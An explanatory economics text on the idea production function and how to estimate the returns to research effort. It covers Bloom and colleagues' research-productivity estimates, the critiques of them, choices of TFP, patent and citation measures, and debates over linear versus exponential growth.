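# Estimating Returns to Research Effort in the Economy-Wide Idea Production Function

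## The idea production function and the number to be estimated

In growth economics, the idea production function links new ideas to research effort and existing knowledge. Economists use it to explain why average income in rich countries keeps rising. GDP per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). The returns to research effort, a number derived from the function, is how many times technology doubles in the long run each time research effort doubles.

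Technology means whatever lets people get more output from the same machines and hours of work. Nobody observes it directly, so economists take the growth of output, subtract the parts due to growth in capital and labour, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP). If output grows by 3% a year, and extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of that and extra labour for 0.7, TFP growth is 1.3% a year. RAND, an American research organisation, describes TFP as the generally accepted proxy for technological progress, innovation and efficiency gains. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes errors in the capital and labour figures.

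The link from research to growth depends on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. The firm can double its output by adding a second factory and workforce, without any new design work. If it also doubles the design time and gets a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories produce three times the original storage. Doubling every input, including design work, has then more than doubled output. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas but on the number of machines per worker, because a million workers need a million computers but can all use the same spreadsheet program.

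### The equation and its parameters

The usual form of the function comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·I^λ

- A is the level of technology, which economy-wide studies usually measure by TFP, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per unit of time.
- I is research effort, for example the number of researchers, or R&D spending divided by researchers' wages.
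- θ is a constant that depends on the units of A and I.
- φ, the knowledge-returns parameter, is the percentage change in the flow of new ideas when existing knowledge rises by 1% and effort stays fixed.
- λ, the duplication parameter, is the percentage change in that flow when effort at one moment rises by 1% and knowledge stays fixed.

Three effects determine the values of φ and λ. The first, which economists call "standing on shoulders," is that earlier discoveries make later ones easier. Romer gives the example of an engineer who has the same years of schooling as an engineer of a century ago but gets more done because she can draw on a hundred years of solved design problems.

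"Fishing out" works in the opposite direction. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. If people find the obvious ideas first, later researchers are left with the harder ones.

Both effects depend on how much people have already discovered, so both act through A, and φ is their net result. It is positive when standing on shoulders is stronger and negative when fishing out is stronger. If φ is zero, the effects cancel, and a researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology whatever the existing stock. An estimate of φ cannot show how large either effect is by itself.

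"Stepping on toes" means that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, as teams racing for the same patent do. This duplication pushes λ below 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas produced at a given moment if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. In principle, λ could exceed 1 if researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.

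Growth economists mostly care about percentage improvements in technology, and dividing the equation by A gives these directly:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ, where β = 1 − φ

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, calls this the Jones law of motion. The change of form matters because the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" usually refers to percentage improvements in this literature. If φ = 0.5, a doubling of technology lets the same researchers add 41% more to it each year, but the base is twice as large, so the growth rate falls by about 29%. Percentage improvements have become harder, although absolute ones have become easier. If φ = −2, a doubling of technology cuts the absolute yearly gain to a quarter and the growth rate to an eighth. Whenever β is positive, constant growth needs ever more research effort, even if φ is also positive.

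### Deriving the returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. The reason for using this ratio becomes clear on a balanced growth path, where technology grows at a constant rate g_A and research effort grows at a constant rate g_I.

1. The law of motion gives g_A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ.
2. Taking logarithms gives ln g_A = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln I.
3. Differentiating with respect to time gives (dg_A/dt)/g_A = λ·g_I − β·g_A.
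4. On a balanced growth path g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and β·g_A = λ·g_I.
5. Dividing by β gives g_A = (λ/β)·g_I = r·g_I.

If r is 0.3 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.3 × 4% = 1.2% a year. At those rates, effort doubles about every 17 years and technology about every 58, so each doubling of technology takes a roughly tenfold increase in effort.

Step 3 also shows why an economy that starts off this path moves towards it. If technology is growing faster than r·g_I, the right side is negative and growth slows; if it is growing more slowly, growth picks up. In the example, if technology starts out growing at 2.4% a year, twice its long-run rate, a formula in Jones's 2022 review implies that closing half the gap takes about ten years when λ is 1. It takes about twenty when λ is 0.5 and β is also halved, so that r is still 0.3. The long-run growth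 rate depends on λ and β only through their ratio, but the speed of the approach depends on λ as well. Estimating r by dividing one observed growth rate by another assumes that the economy was already close to its balanced path.

The same algebra defines r in terms of doublings. Solving step 1 for A while g_A is constant gives A = (θ/g_A)^(1/β)·I^r. Suppose a government permanently doubles the share of the workforce in research, while the workforce grows at the same rate as before. Technology eventually reaches 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached, which is 23% higher for r = 0.3. Growth is faster during the transition and then returns to its old rate.

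### Romer's model and Jones's

Romer's 1990 model is the special case in which φ and λ both equal 1. β is then zero, and the law of motion reduces to g_A = θ·I, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. (Romer measured research input by researchers' human capital, meaning their education and training, but the structure is the same.) A constant research workforce sustains constant growth forever, and permanently doubling it permanently doubles the growth rate. The ratio r has no finite value because its denominator is zero.

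Romer acknowledged that his model's result depended on φ = 1, writing that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He treated whether research opportunities were petering out as an empirical question, saw no sign of it in recent history, and chose the linear form partly because it made the algebra easier.

If φ = 1 and the research workforce grows steadily, the growth rate of technology rises exponentially. Jones argued in 1995 that the time series of industrialised economies contradict this prediction, and proposed a version of Romer's model with φ below 1. In that version, a constant research workforce still improves technology without limit, but the growth rate falls towards zero. With λ = 1 and r = 0.3, each doubling of technology would cut the growth rate to about a tenth of what it was. Lasting growth therefore requires growing research effort. Because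 the share of people who do research cannot rise forever, human research effort must eventually grow no faster than the population, apart from gains in researchers' quality. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because research produces the growth, but its long-run rate is determined by population growth, which the model takes as given.

Much of the disagreement between the two models is therefore about how close φ is to 1, and small differences near 1 have large consequences. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.95, r is 20, and research effort growing by just 0.1% a year would sustain technology growth of 2%. With φ = −2, effort would have to grow by 6% a year to sustain the same growth.

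Schumpeterian (fully endogenous) theory keeps φ = 1 but assumes that the number of products grows with the economy, so a larger research workforce is spread over more products and research effort per product does not rise. Long-run growth then depends on the share of resources devoted to research. Economists still dispute whether this theory or semi-endogenous theory fits the data better (Herzer 2020, *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*).

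### Why the number matters

If semi-endogenous theory is right, r converts a forecast of research effort into a forecast of growth. With r at 0.3, if growth in research effort slowed from 4% to 1% a year, technology growth would eventually fall from 1.2% to 0.3%. Jones's 2022 review warns of this kind of slowdown, because rising education and a rising share of people in research have lifted American growth above its long-run rate, and neither can rise forever. r also affects what happens if machines take over research. The number of human researchers can grow only as fast as population and training allow, but an economy can turn part of its output into more computers. Better technology would then raise research effort, which would improve technology further, and the strength of that loop depends on r. For AI software that does all its own research on a fixed stock of computers, Epoch AI's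 *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the threshold for runaway growth at r = 1. For a whole economy, World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* lists diminishing returns in technology sectors as one of three factors that determine whether growth explodes, along with labour's share of income and the share of tasks that machines perform.

### Converting between notations

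Authors report the same relationship in different ways, and a reader who compares two estimates has to convert them first.

| What the authors report | Where it appears | φ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ and λ | Jones, 2004; Herzer | as reported | 1 − φ | λ/(1 − φ) |
| β and λ | Erdil and colleagues | 1 − β | as reported | λ/β |
| β, with λ set to 1 | Jones, 2022, for the United States | 1 − β | as reported | 1/β |
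| r alone | summaries of other estimates | 1 − λ/r | λ/r | as reported |

The third row needs the most care. Jones's 2022 review gives β of about 3 for the United States assuming λ is 1, which means φ is about −2 and r is about one third. If λ is 0.5, the same r implies β of 1.5 and φ of −0.5. If λ is 0.25, the same r implies β of 0.75 and φ of +0.25, so φ changes sign and standing on shoulders outweighs fishing out. Setting λ to 1 is still a common convention. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) adopt it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, partly because economists have not agreed on another value, and partly because their measure of effort, R&D spending divided by wages, already gives less weight to less talented and lower-paid researchers. They report their results as research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, which under this convention equals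 θ·A^(−β).

Some letters also change meaning from one paper to the next. In Herzer's paper, β measures how much the spread of products dilutes research, while in *Growth* (Jones 1998) it links the number of products to the size of the population. Neither β stands for 1 − φ. Different authors write research effort as R, S, X, E, L_A or H_A.

The meaning of A also varies between models, though this is easier to miss. In Jones's 2004 and 2022 models, A is a stock of ideas and output depends on A^σ, where σ measures how strongly ideas raise production. In the simple versions, TFP is A^σ, so it grows at σ·r times the growth rate of effort. Most economy-wide studies put TFP directly into the law of motion and therefore estimate σ·λ/β, which equals λ/β for the underlying stock of ideas only if σ is 1.

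## Making a first estimate from the growth of output and effort

The simplest way to estimate r is to compare the rate of decline in research productivity with the rate of technological improvement. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., *American Economic Review*, 2020) does this for the American economy and for several individual technologies.

With λ set to 1, research productivity falls β times as fast as technology grows. The calculation has four steps:

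1. Divide technology's growth rate in each year or decade by research effort in the same period. The result is research productivity.
2. Find the average yearly rate at which research productivity falls.
3. Divide that rate by technology's average growth rate to get β.
4. Divide 1 by β to get r.

Suppose effort grows by 4% a year and technology by a steady 1.25%. Research productivity then falls by 4% a year, so β is 4/1.25 = 3.2 and r is 1/3.2 = 0.31. Effort has to double about every 17 years to hold growth steady. Technology improves by about 24% in that time, so a 24% improvement is enough to halve the percentage gain from a given amount of research.

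### The result for the American economy

Bloom and colleagues cover 1930 to 2015 and average TFP growth over each decade, except that the last period runs from 2000 to 2014. They use Robert Gordon's estimates for the 1930s and 1940s, and the private-business TFP series of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from 1950 onwards. The BLS subtracts the contribution of R&D and other intellectual property from TFP growth. Bloom and colleagues add it back because the measure would otherwise omit part of what research achieved.

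To measure effort, they start with investment in intellectual property products in the national accounts, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. They divide this spending by the average yearly earnings of men with at least four years of college, and call the result the effective number of researchers. If a country spends $20 billion when such a graduate earns $100,000, it has 200,000 effective researchers, and if spending and earnings both double, it still has 200,000. Dividing by consumer prices instead would make measured research productivity fall even if Romer's model were correct, because wages rise with technology and a fixed number of researchers therefore costs more each year in real terms.

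Effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. TFP growth fell from 1.82% a year in the 1930s to 1.01% in 2000–2014, according to figures from the paper's data files reported by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, halving about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort, and less than a factor of two from slower TFP growth. In the 1990s, though, TFP growth recovered so strongly that research productivity rose slightly.

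In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues reported a β of 3.4 for the whole economy, based on a yearly decline of 5.3%, although elsewhere in the paper they put the decline at 5.1%. Their later tables imply average TFP growth of about 1.64% a year. With a decline of 5.1%, that gives a β of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.32.

This figure depends on the choice of wage series. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. Graduate earnings would then understate the rise in pay for an equally able researcher, and the method would overstate the growth of effort. As a rough correction, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, added 1 percentage point a year to wage growth. Research productivity then falls by 4.1% a year and β is 2.5, so r is 0.40. When they divided spending by GDP per person instead of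 wages, β was 2.6 and r was 0.38.

Anyone using this r in a growth model also needs to know which kind of technology it describes. Hicks-neutral technology multiplies the contribution of capital and labour together, while labour-augmenting technology multiplies labour alone. Bloom and colleagues write A as labour-augmenting in one of their equations, but the TFP series they use measures Hicks-neutral technology. If labour receives two-thirds of income, a 1% rise in TFP corresponds to a 1.5% rise in labour-augmenting technology, so the same data give β of about 2.1 and r of about 0.48 for labour-augmenting technology. The r of 0.32 from the TFP data describes Hicks-neutral technology, and using it in a model with labour-augmenting technology would understate the returns to research by a third.

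### When growth is not balanced

An even quicker estimate divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. For the United States this gives 1.64/4.3 = 0.38, compared with 0.32 from the fall in research productivity. The two estimates would agree on a balanced growth path. They differ here because TFP growth was falling, so the economy was not on such a path.

The gap can be much larger. In an economy with λ = 1 and β = 3.2, effort has long grown by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. If effort growth then drops to 1% a year, technology growth will eventually fall to 0.31%, but after 20 years it is still 0.81%. Growth falls slowly because the economy keeps the large research workforce it built up earlier, and technology has not yet advanced far enough to bring down the percentage gains from that workforce. Over the 20 years, technology grows by an average of 0.99%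 a year. An economist who divides this by effort growth of 1% gets r = 0.99, about three times the true value.

The table shows the results of both calculations for the first 20 years after a change in effort growth. The true r is 0.31 in every row, and β is 1.6 in the rows where λ is 0.5.

| Change in effort growth | True λ | Average technology growth | r from the two growth rates | r from falling research productivity, assuming λ = 1 |
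|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 1% | 1 | 0.99% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4% to 1% | 0.5 | 1.10% | 1.10 | 0.49 |
| 1% to 4% | 1 | 0.42% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1% to 4% | 0.5 | 0.36% | 0.09 | 0.14 |

When λ is 1, the four-step calculation gives the right answer even off the balanced path, because research productivity then depends only on the current level of technology. When λ is below 1, duplication causes part of the fall in research productivity, but the calculation counts that part as an effect of advancing technology. The estimate of r is still correct on a balanced path, because the estimate of β is too high by exactly the factor needed to offset the wrong λ, but off the path the two errors don't cancel.

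The resulting error is modest for the American data. If λ is 0.5, the same growth rates imply β of about 1.8 and r of about 0.28 instead of 0.32. The averages cover seven decades, and TFP growth fell by less than 1% of its value each year, so the transition matters less than in the example. It could dominate an estimate made over ten or twenty years in which research budgets suddenly boomed or stalled. The four steps cannot be used to estimate λ, which requires statistical estimators that use the ups and downs of effort.

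### Why the authors looked at single technologies

The ratio of growth to researchers can fall for the whole economy even if researchers remain just as productive at improving each product. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 10 products, and 100 researchers are enough to improve each product by 2% a year. Later the economy has 23,000 researchers and 230 products. Each product still has 100 researchers and improves by 2% a year, but 2% divided by the total number of researchers has fallen by a factor of 23. Schumpeterian theorists explain the aggregate evidence this way. To test the explanation, Bloom and colleagues needed products that stayed the same for decades and whose research they could count separately.

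Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 35% growth a year. To measure effort, they added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by graduate wages. Effort rose by a factor of 18 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. But many of these firms also do research that has little to do with transistor density. At Intel, semiconductors made up 75% of patents in 1970 and 8% by 2010. When they weighted each firm's R&D by its share of semiconductor patents, they found that research productivity fell by a factor of 8.

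"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in American crop yields per acre with public and private research on each crop. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 52.

The table gives their 2017 results, with r calculated as 1/β. The crop rows count only research on seeds.

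| Output | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Half-life in years | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – | – |
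| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – | – |

The crop figures depend heavily on which research is included. Adding research on pesticides, herbicides and other crop protection lowers β to 4.5 for corn, 3.8 for soybeans and 3.7 for wheat. For cotton, β becomes −0.9 because research productivity rose over the period.

Life expectancy in rich countries has grown by a roughly constant number of years per decade rather than by a constant percentage, so Bloom and colleagues measured medical output as years of life saved, and for drugs as the number of approvals. The medical cases have no β because β describes the decline in percentage growth and would have no comparable meaning in those units. Research productivity still fell in most of these cases, though not steadily. For cancer, it rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years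 of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

These results are evidence against the idea that growing effort was merely spreading over more products, since effort rose steeply within single products without faster improvement. Bloom and colleagues, who also looked for the same decline inside individual firms, acknowledge one remaining possibility, that all the extra researchers are improving existing products while a constant number invent new ones as productively as ever. They think this unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which the number of researchers inventing new products stays constant while the population grows.

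### Why β is so much lower for chips than for the economy

Research productivity fell at similar rates for chips (6.8% a year) and the whole economy (5.1%). But β is 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the economy, because transistor counts grew by 35% a year and TFP by only 1.64%. Bloom and colleagues consider the difference real. They argue that chips offered unusually good opportunities for improvement, and that demand for computing was so strong that firms kept expanding research even as its productivity fell.

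Part of the difference, however, comes from the unit of measurement. A chip with twice as many transistors is not worth twice as much to its user. If a chip's value doubled only once for every ten doublings of its transistor count, value would grow by 3.5% a year instead of 35%, and the same history of research would give a β of about 2 instead of 0.2. Transistor counts, bushels per acre and TFP are different scales, so an estimate of β on one cannot be used for another.

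The estimate also depends on which research is counted. Chip makers benefit from materials science and better computers, but the chip case counts only the R&D of semiconductor and equipment firms. Outside research makes the counted researchers look more productive, and if its contribution grows over time, it hides part of the decline in their productivity and lowers the estimate of β. Economy-wide data also include the materials scientists and computer designers, at least those who work in the same country.

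For both reasons, the r of 5 for transistors does not mean that doubling all research would raise technology 32-fold. The single-technology cases are evidence on whether research productivity falls within a product, but the aggregate calculation is the relevant one for an economy-wide r.

### Which criticisms affect the aggregate estimate

Guzey and colleagues dispute nearly every part of the paper. Their most general objection is that its definition of an idea changes from case to case. For chips, an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but for medicine it adds a fixed amount of life. If a chip idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose by a factor of about 64,000 between 1971 and 2014, rather than falling by a factor of 18. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, also questions the use of percentage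 growth as the benchmark, and the OECD notes that many researchers do not frame the question this way.

The objection is a good one against the paper's title, but it does not change r. The law of motion allows for both descriptions of the chip data. With β at 0.2, φ is 0.8, so the same number of researchers adds more transistors each year while the percentage gain shrinks. Guzey and colleagues themselves accept that the form of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth, which is what β measures.

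They also observe that American TFP since 1950 looks more linear than exponential. Under linear growth, the percentage growth rate falls over time, which is a reason to distrust a quick estimate based on the ratio of two growth rates, but it does not make research look more productive. In a September 2021 reply, Bloom and colleagues argued that if even linear growth takes exponentially rising effort, exponential growth must be harder still.

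Guzey and colleagues then try to overturn the chip result with four assumptions. They start from the 18-fold rise in effort and do the following:

- They exclude research unrelated to semiconductors, which leaves an 8-fold rise. Bloom and colleagues had already made this adjustment as a check.
- They suppose that semiconductor research now serves twice as many uses besides denser chips, which leaves a 4-fold rise.
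- They suppose that the typical chip researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and has a quarter as many ideas, which leaves no rise at all.
- They suppose that older, more bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to produce an idea and get it into use, which turns the rise into a fall by half.

They present this as a hypothetical exercise and say they find constant research productivity for chips implausible. The adjustments for unrelated research don't apply to the aggregate figure, which is meant to include all research, but the other two assumptions could affect it.

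Bloom and colleagues use wages to give less weight to less able researchers, but Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies far less than ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, the engineer who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. If the talent of the average American researcher had also fallen by a factor of four, aggregate effort would have risen about 6-fold instead of 23-fold, and r would be about 0.51 instead of 0.32. This is an extreme case, because an engineer who leaves chips for software lowers the talent available to chip makers but remains in the national research workforce.

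The method also treats θ as constant, though bureaucracy could have lowered it. If worse institutions had halved θ since the 1930s, that fall would account for nearly 1 percentage point of the yearly decline in research productivity, and β would be about 2.5 and r about 0.40. An economist with only the two aggregate series cannot tell a gradual fall in θ from a higher β.

Several of Guzey and colleagues' other points concern only particular cases. Weeds and pests become resistant to chemicals, so some farm research only keeps yields from falling and doesn't appear as growth. The cancer figures use death rates among diagnosed patients, while the heart disease figures use deaths in the whole population, so prevention counts as progress against heart disease but not against cancer. They also argue that no study of one technology could show whether ideas in general are getting harder to find,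 since new fields keep replacing old ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This is an argument for using aggregate data, and it doesn't change the aggregate estimate.

Their objection that TFP is a poor measure of innovation does bear directly on that estimate. Bloom and colleagues answer that research inputs double every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could have stayed constant only if true growth rates had doubled just as often. No plausible correction to TFP has that pattern. If official figures missed 1 percentage point of growth in every year, research productivity would still have fallen by nearly 5% a year, but β would drop to about 1.8 and r would rise from 0.32 to about 0.55. An error in measured growth could therefore raise r by more than two-thirds without overturning the finding that research productivity has fallen.

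## Choosing a measure of new ideas

Every estimate of r needs a series for A, but nobody can count ideas directly. Economists use TFP, patents, and counts or citations of scientific papers as substitutes. Most uses of r concern the effect of research on output, so a good substitute has to reflect what ideas contribute to output.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Likely effect on r |
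|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | Anything that raises output from the same capital and labour | Benefits outside GDP, and ideas not yet in use | Too high if it includes gains from schooling or better allocation; too low if official figures understate growth |
| Patents | Inventions that someone thought worth protecting | Unpatented ideas, and differences in value | Too high for the United States since 1980 |
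| Papers and citations | Published science, including work with no commercial use yet | Secret research, and practical value | Too high when papers become easier to produce |

### How accounting choices change TFP

Because TFP is a residual, it depends on how economists calculate the contributions of capital and labour. Erdil and colleagues list several choices that can change the TFP estimate substantially.

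One choice is whether to leave the effect of better schooling in TFP. Measuring labour in hours leaves it in, while giving more weight to the hours of educated workers removes it. Using a standard series for American business, Philippon (2022) finds in *Additive Growth* that from 1947 to 2019, TFP rose by an average of 2.8% of its 1947 level per year with the effect of education included, and by 2.1% with it removed. General schooling is not a product of research, so an estimate of r should normally exclude its effect.

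Output also rises when workers and machines move to where they are more productive, even if nobody has a new idea. TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, and Jones attributes the fall to worsening allocation, because the stock of ideas did not shrink. As discrimination against women and Black Americans declined in the United States, more people entered occupations that suited their talents. Jones uses an estimate by Hsieh and colleagues that this added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010.

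Removing the gain from better allocation lowers r. Jones starts from growth in American GDP per person of about 2% a year since 1950. Rising education accounts for 0.5 percentage points and a rising share of people in work for 0.2, which leaves 1.3% for TFP. Subtracting 0.3 points for better allocation leaves 1.0% for ideas. The table shows each growth rate divided by effort growth of 3% a year.

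| What counts as technology | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|
| TFP with education left in | 1.8% | 0.60 |
| TFP with education taken out | 1.3% | 0.43 |
| Ideas alone, with better allocation also taken out | 1.0% | 0.33 |

Taking out allocation reduces r by 23%, whatever the growth rate of effort. The levels of r in the table are not evidence, because Jones assumed an r of one third and worked out the 3% from it. They are also for labour-augmenting technology, so they can't be compared with the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data. Jones stresses that the 0.3 points are uncertain. Bils, Klenow and Ruane found that allocation within American manufacturing had worsened, although they think at least two-thirds of the change may be measurement error. If allocation did worsen overall, correcting for it would raise r.

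Measured TFP growth also depends on factor shares, the weights on capital and labour. Economists usually calculate labour's share of income from wage payments and treat the rest as capital's share. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%. With a capital share of one third, TFP growth is 3 − 1.33 − 0.67 = 1.0%. With a capital share of 0.4, it is 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8%, and a quick estimate of r falls by a fifth. The usual method overstates capital's share if it misses some forms of pay or counts monopoly profits as a return on capital. Where capital is growing faster than labour, those errors make the estimate of r too low.

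Some countries' real GDP is disputed. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates for China. One uses official figures and puts TFP growth at 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. The other uses a higher figure for output in 1978 and puts TFP growth at around zero. Dividing each by the same growth in research effort would give a substantial r for the first and an r near zero for the second. American GDP figures are much less controversial.

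### Patents

A patent has a date, a technical field and an owner, so economists often use patents to study individual firms. Bloom and colleagues note that American patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit the idea that a constant flow of inventions produces constant percentage growth. This pattern ended around 1980. Herzer quotes Charles Jones's observation that the number of patents has since more than quadrupled while growth rates have been more or less stable.

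Herzer tests whether the stock of patents could be used to measure the stock of ideas. Herzer adds up American patent applications since 1933 and subtracts 15% of the accumulated stock each year. This stock grew by about 2.8% a year between 1980 and 2014. Better technology also leads firms to invest in more capital, so with a capital share of one third, output per worker should grow about one and a half times as fast as technology. Herzer puts the implied growth at 4.3% a year, but output per worker grew by 1.6%.

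Even if ideas explained all of that 1.6%, technology would have grown by only about 1.1% a year. Using the patent stock instead would make r about 2.6 times too high. Herzer also finds that the growth rate of the patent stock drifts over time, whereas growth in output per worker tends to return to an average. Both results are a problem for the many regressions that use patents to measure ideas.

Changes in the law can raise or lower patent counts without any change in research. When a government allows patents on a new kind of invention, applications rise and research appears more productive. Stricter rules have the opposite effect. For example, American wheat breeders could apply for patent-like certificates only after the Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 (Alston and Pardey, 2022, *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*). A count of certificates therefore starts in 1971, even though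 breeders had produced varieties before then.

### Papers and citations

Papers cover basic science that may not affect output or lead to a patent for decades. A simple count of papers leaves out research that firms keep secret. It also gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery. Weighting papers by citations partly corrects this second problem, but recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and the total number of citations rises when researchers publish more papers or write longer reference lists.

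Counts can also grow faster than ideas do. Monthly submissions to arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, grew from under 10,000 in the mid-2010s to over 20,000 by 2024.

If submissions measured the flow of ideas, that flow would have more than doubled in about a decade. It may well have risen, but the count alone cannot show this, because it would also grow if more researchers posted their work there, if they split the same results among more papers, or if new tools made papers quicker to write.

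### Percentage gains or absolute gains

Even with a perfect TFP series, an economist has to decide what counts as a constant flow of ideas. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises productivity by a constant percentage on average. They call this "just a convenient definition" and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Brad DeLong, who questioned percentage growth as the benchmark in an Equitable Growth comment, adds that innovations now do less for people's wellbeing because people are so much richer, which he finds unsurprising.

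Philippon argues that TFP grows by a constant absolute amount. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was a gain of 2.45% at first, but only half that once TFP had doubled, about 40 years later. On this view, economists should have expected the slowdown in American productivity growth.

To test this, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to data from 1947 to 1983, and used each to forecast TFP from 1984 to 2019. The straight line came close, and the exponential forecast was much too high. In repeated ten-year forecasts for 23 countries, using data from 1890 onward, the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger. However, Philippon finds that the yearly gain increased between 1650 and 1700, around 1830 and around 1930, and links the increases to technologies with many uses, such as electricity. A long-range forecast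 therefore depends on whether another such increase occurs.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeat the comparison with models whose trends can change over time. (Jones here is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones, who proposed the law of motion.) They start by giving the exponential model 90% of the weight, then shift weight towards whichever model forecasts better. By 2022 almost all the weight is on the linear model. They acknowledge that they could not reject a model whose path curves upwards more gently than an exponential.

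The exact shape of TFP growth also depends on how TFP is defined. In Philippon's tests on American business data with education taken out, neither Hicks-neutral nor labour-augmenting TFP shows a statistically significant trend in its yearly gains. But one series is a power of the other, so they cannot both grow linearly. The data since 1947 are good evidence against constant exponential growth, but not proof that growth is exactly linear.

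Growth economists have given Philippon a mixed reception. In *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, an opinion column about the 2022 paper, David Weil of Brown University objects that inventions build on one another. If one invention makes people 5% more productive, next year's inventor also works in a better laboratory. Weil also sees no reason for the pace of invention to be fixed, because it depends on how hard the problems are and how much research people do. Gregory Mankiw of Harvard calls the approach "clever" without fully endorsing it, and says it suggests that past growth rates will not return.

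Weil's point about the amount of research matters most for r, because Philippon's forecasts use no data on research effort. If the yearly gain in TFP stayed the same while American research effort kept growing, each researcher was adding less and less to TFP, even in absolute terms. Charles Jones makes the same point from the estimate that φ is about −2.

Callum Jones and colleagues suggest instead that φ is close to zero. When φ is exactly zero, the law of motion becomes dA/dt = θ·I^λ. If effort rises but the yearly gain does not, λ must also be zero, and extra research would have no effect. Jones and colleagues accept that linear growth does not explain falling research productivity.

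Philippon's case is stronger against models like Romer's, in which φ is 1. Philippon calculates that if the surge in American productivity of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, TFP today would be 58% higher under exponential growth, which seems implausible, and 10% higher under linear growth. With β at about 3, the effect would be smaller still, because the early advance would have made later ones harder.

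Linear growth would nevertheless change how economists should use r. Philippon mentions that strongly diminishing returns could reconcile linear growth with rising effort, if every doubling of effort eventually adds the same absolute amount to TFP. In that case r falls over time. Effort growing by 4.3% a year doubles about every 16 years, and TFP rises by about 0.39 with each doubling. That is a 39% improvement on the 1947 level of 1, equivalent to an r of 0.48, but only a 14% improvement on the 2019 level of about 2.76, equivalent to an r of 0.19. An average r for the whole period would then overstate the returns to future research.

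Erdil and colleagues' rule for such cases is to choose a form of A that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. Here that would be the exponential of TFP, not TFP itself.

### Crop yields and crop varieties

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey accept that productivity growth per unit of research has fallen. Their figures for the American economy show a 38-fold decline between 1935 and 2005, close to Bloom and colleagues' result. But they dispute that the decline means researchers have become less productive.

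Their main objection is about timing. Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth in the same period, or in the next few years for agriculture, and assume that the gains last forever. But a new crop variety can take decades to develop and spread, and it loses value as pests adapt and better varieties replace it. Agricultural economists therefore usually write

TFP = c·K^b

where c and b are constants and K is the stock of knowledge in use, a weighted sum of past research. In two widely used versions, the weight on a given year's research rises for some years and then falls to zero after 35 or 50 years. A constant research budget eventually produces no growth in these models, because new knowledge only replaces what farmers have stopped using. Growth can then slow relative to research spending even if each dollar adds as much to K as before.

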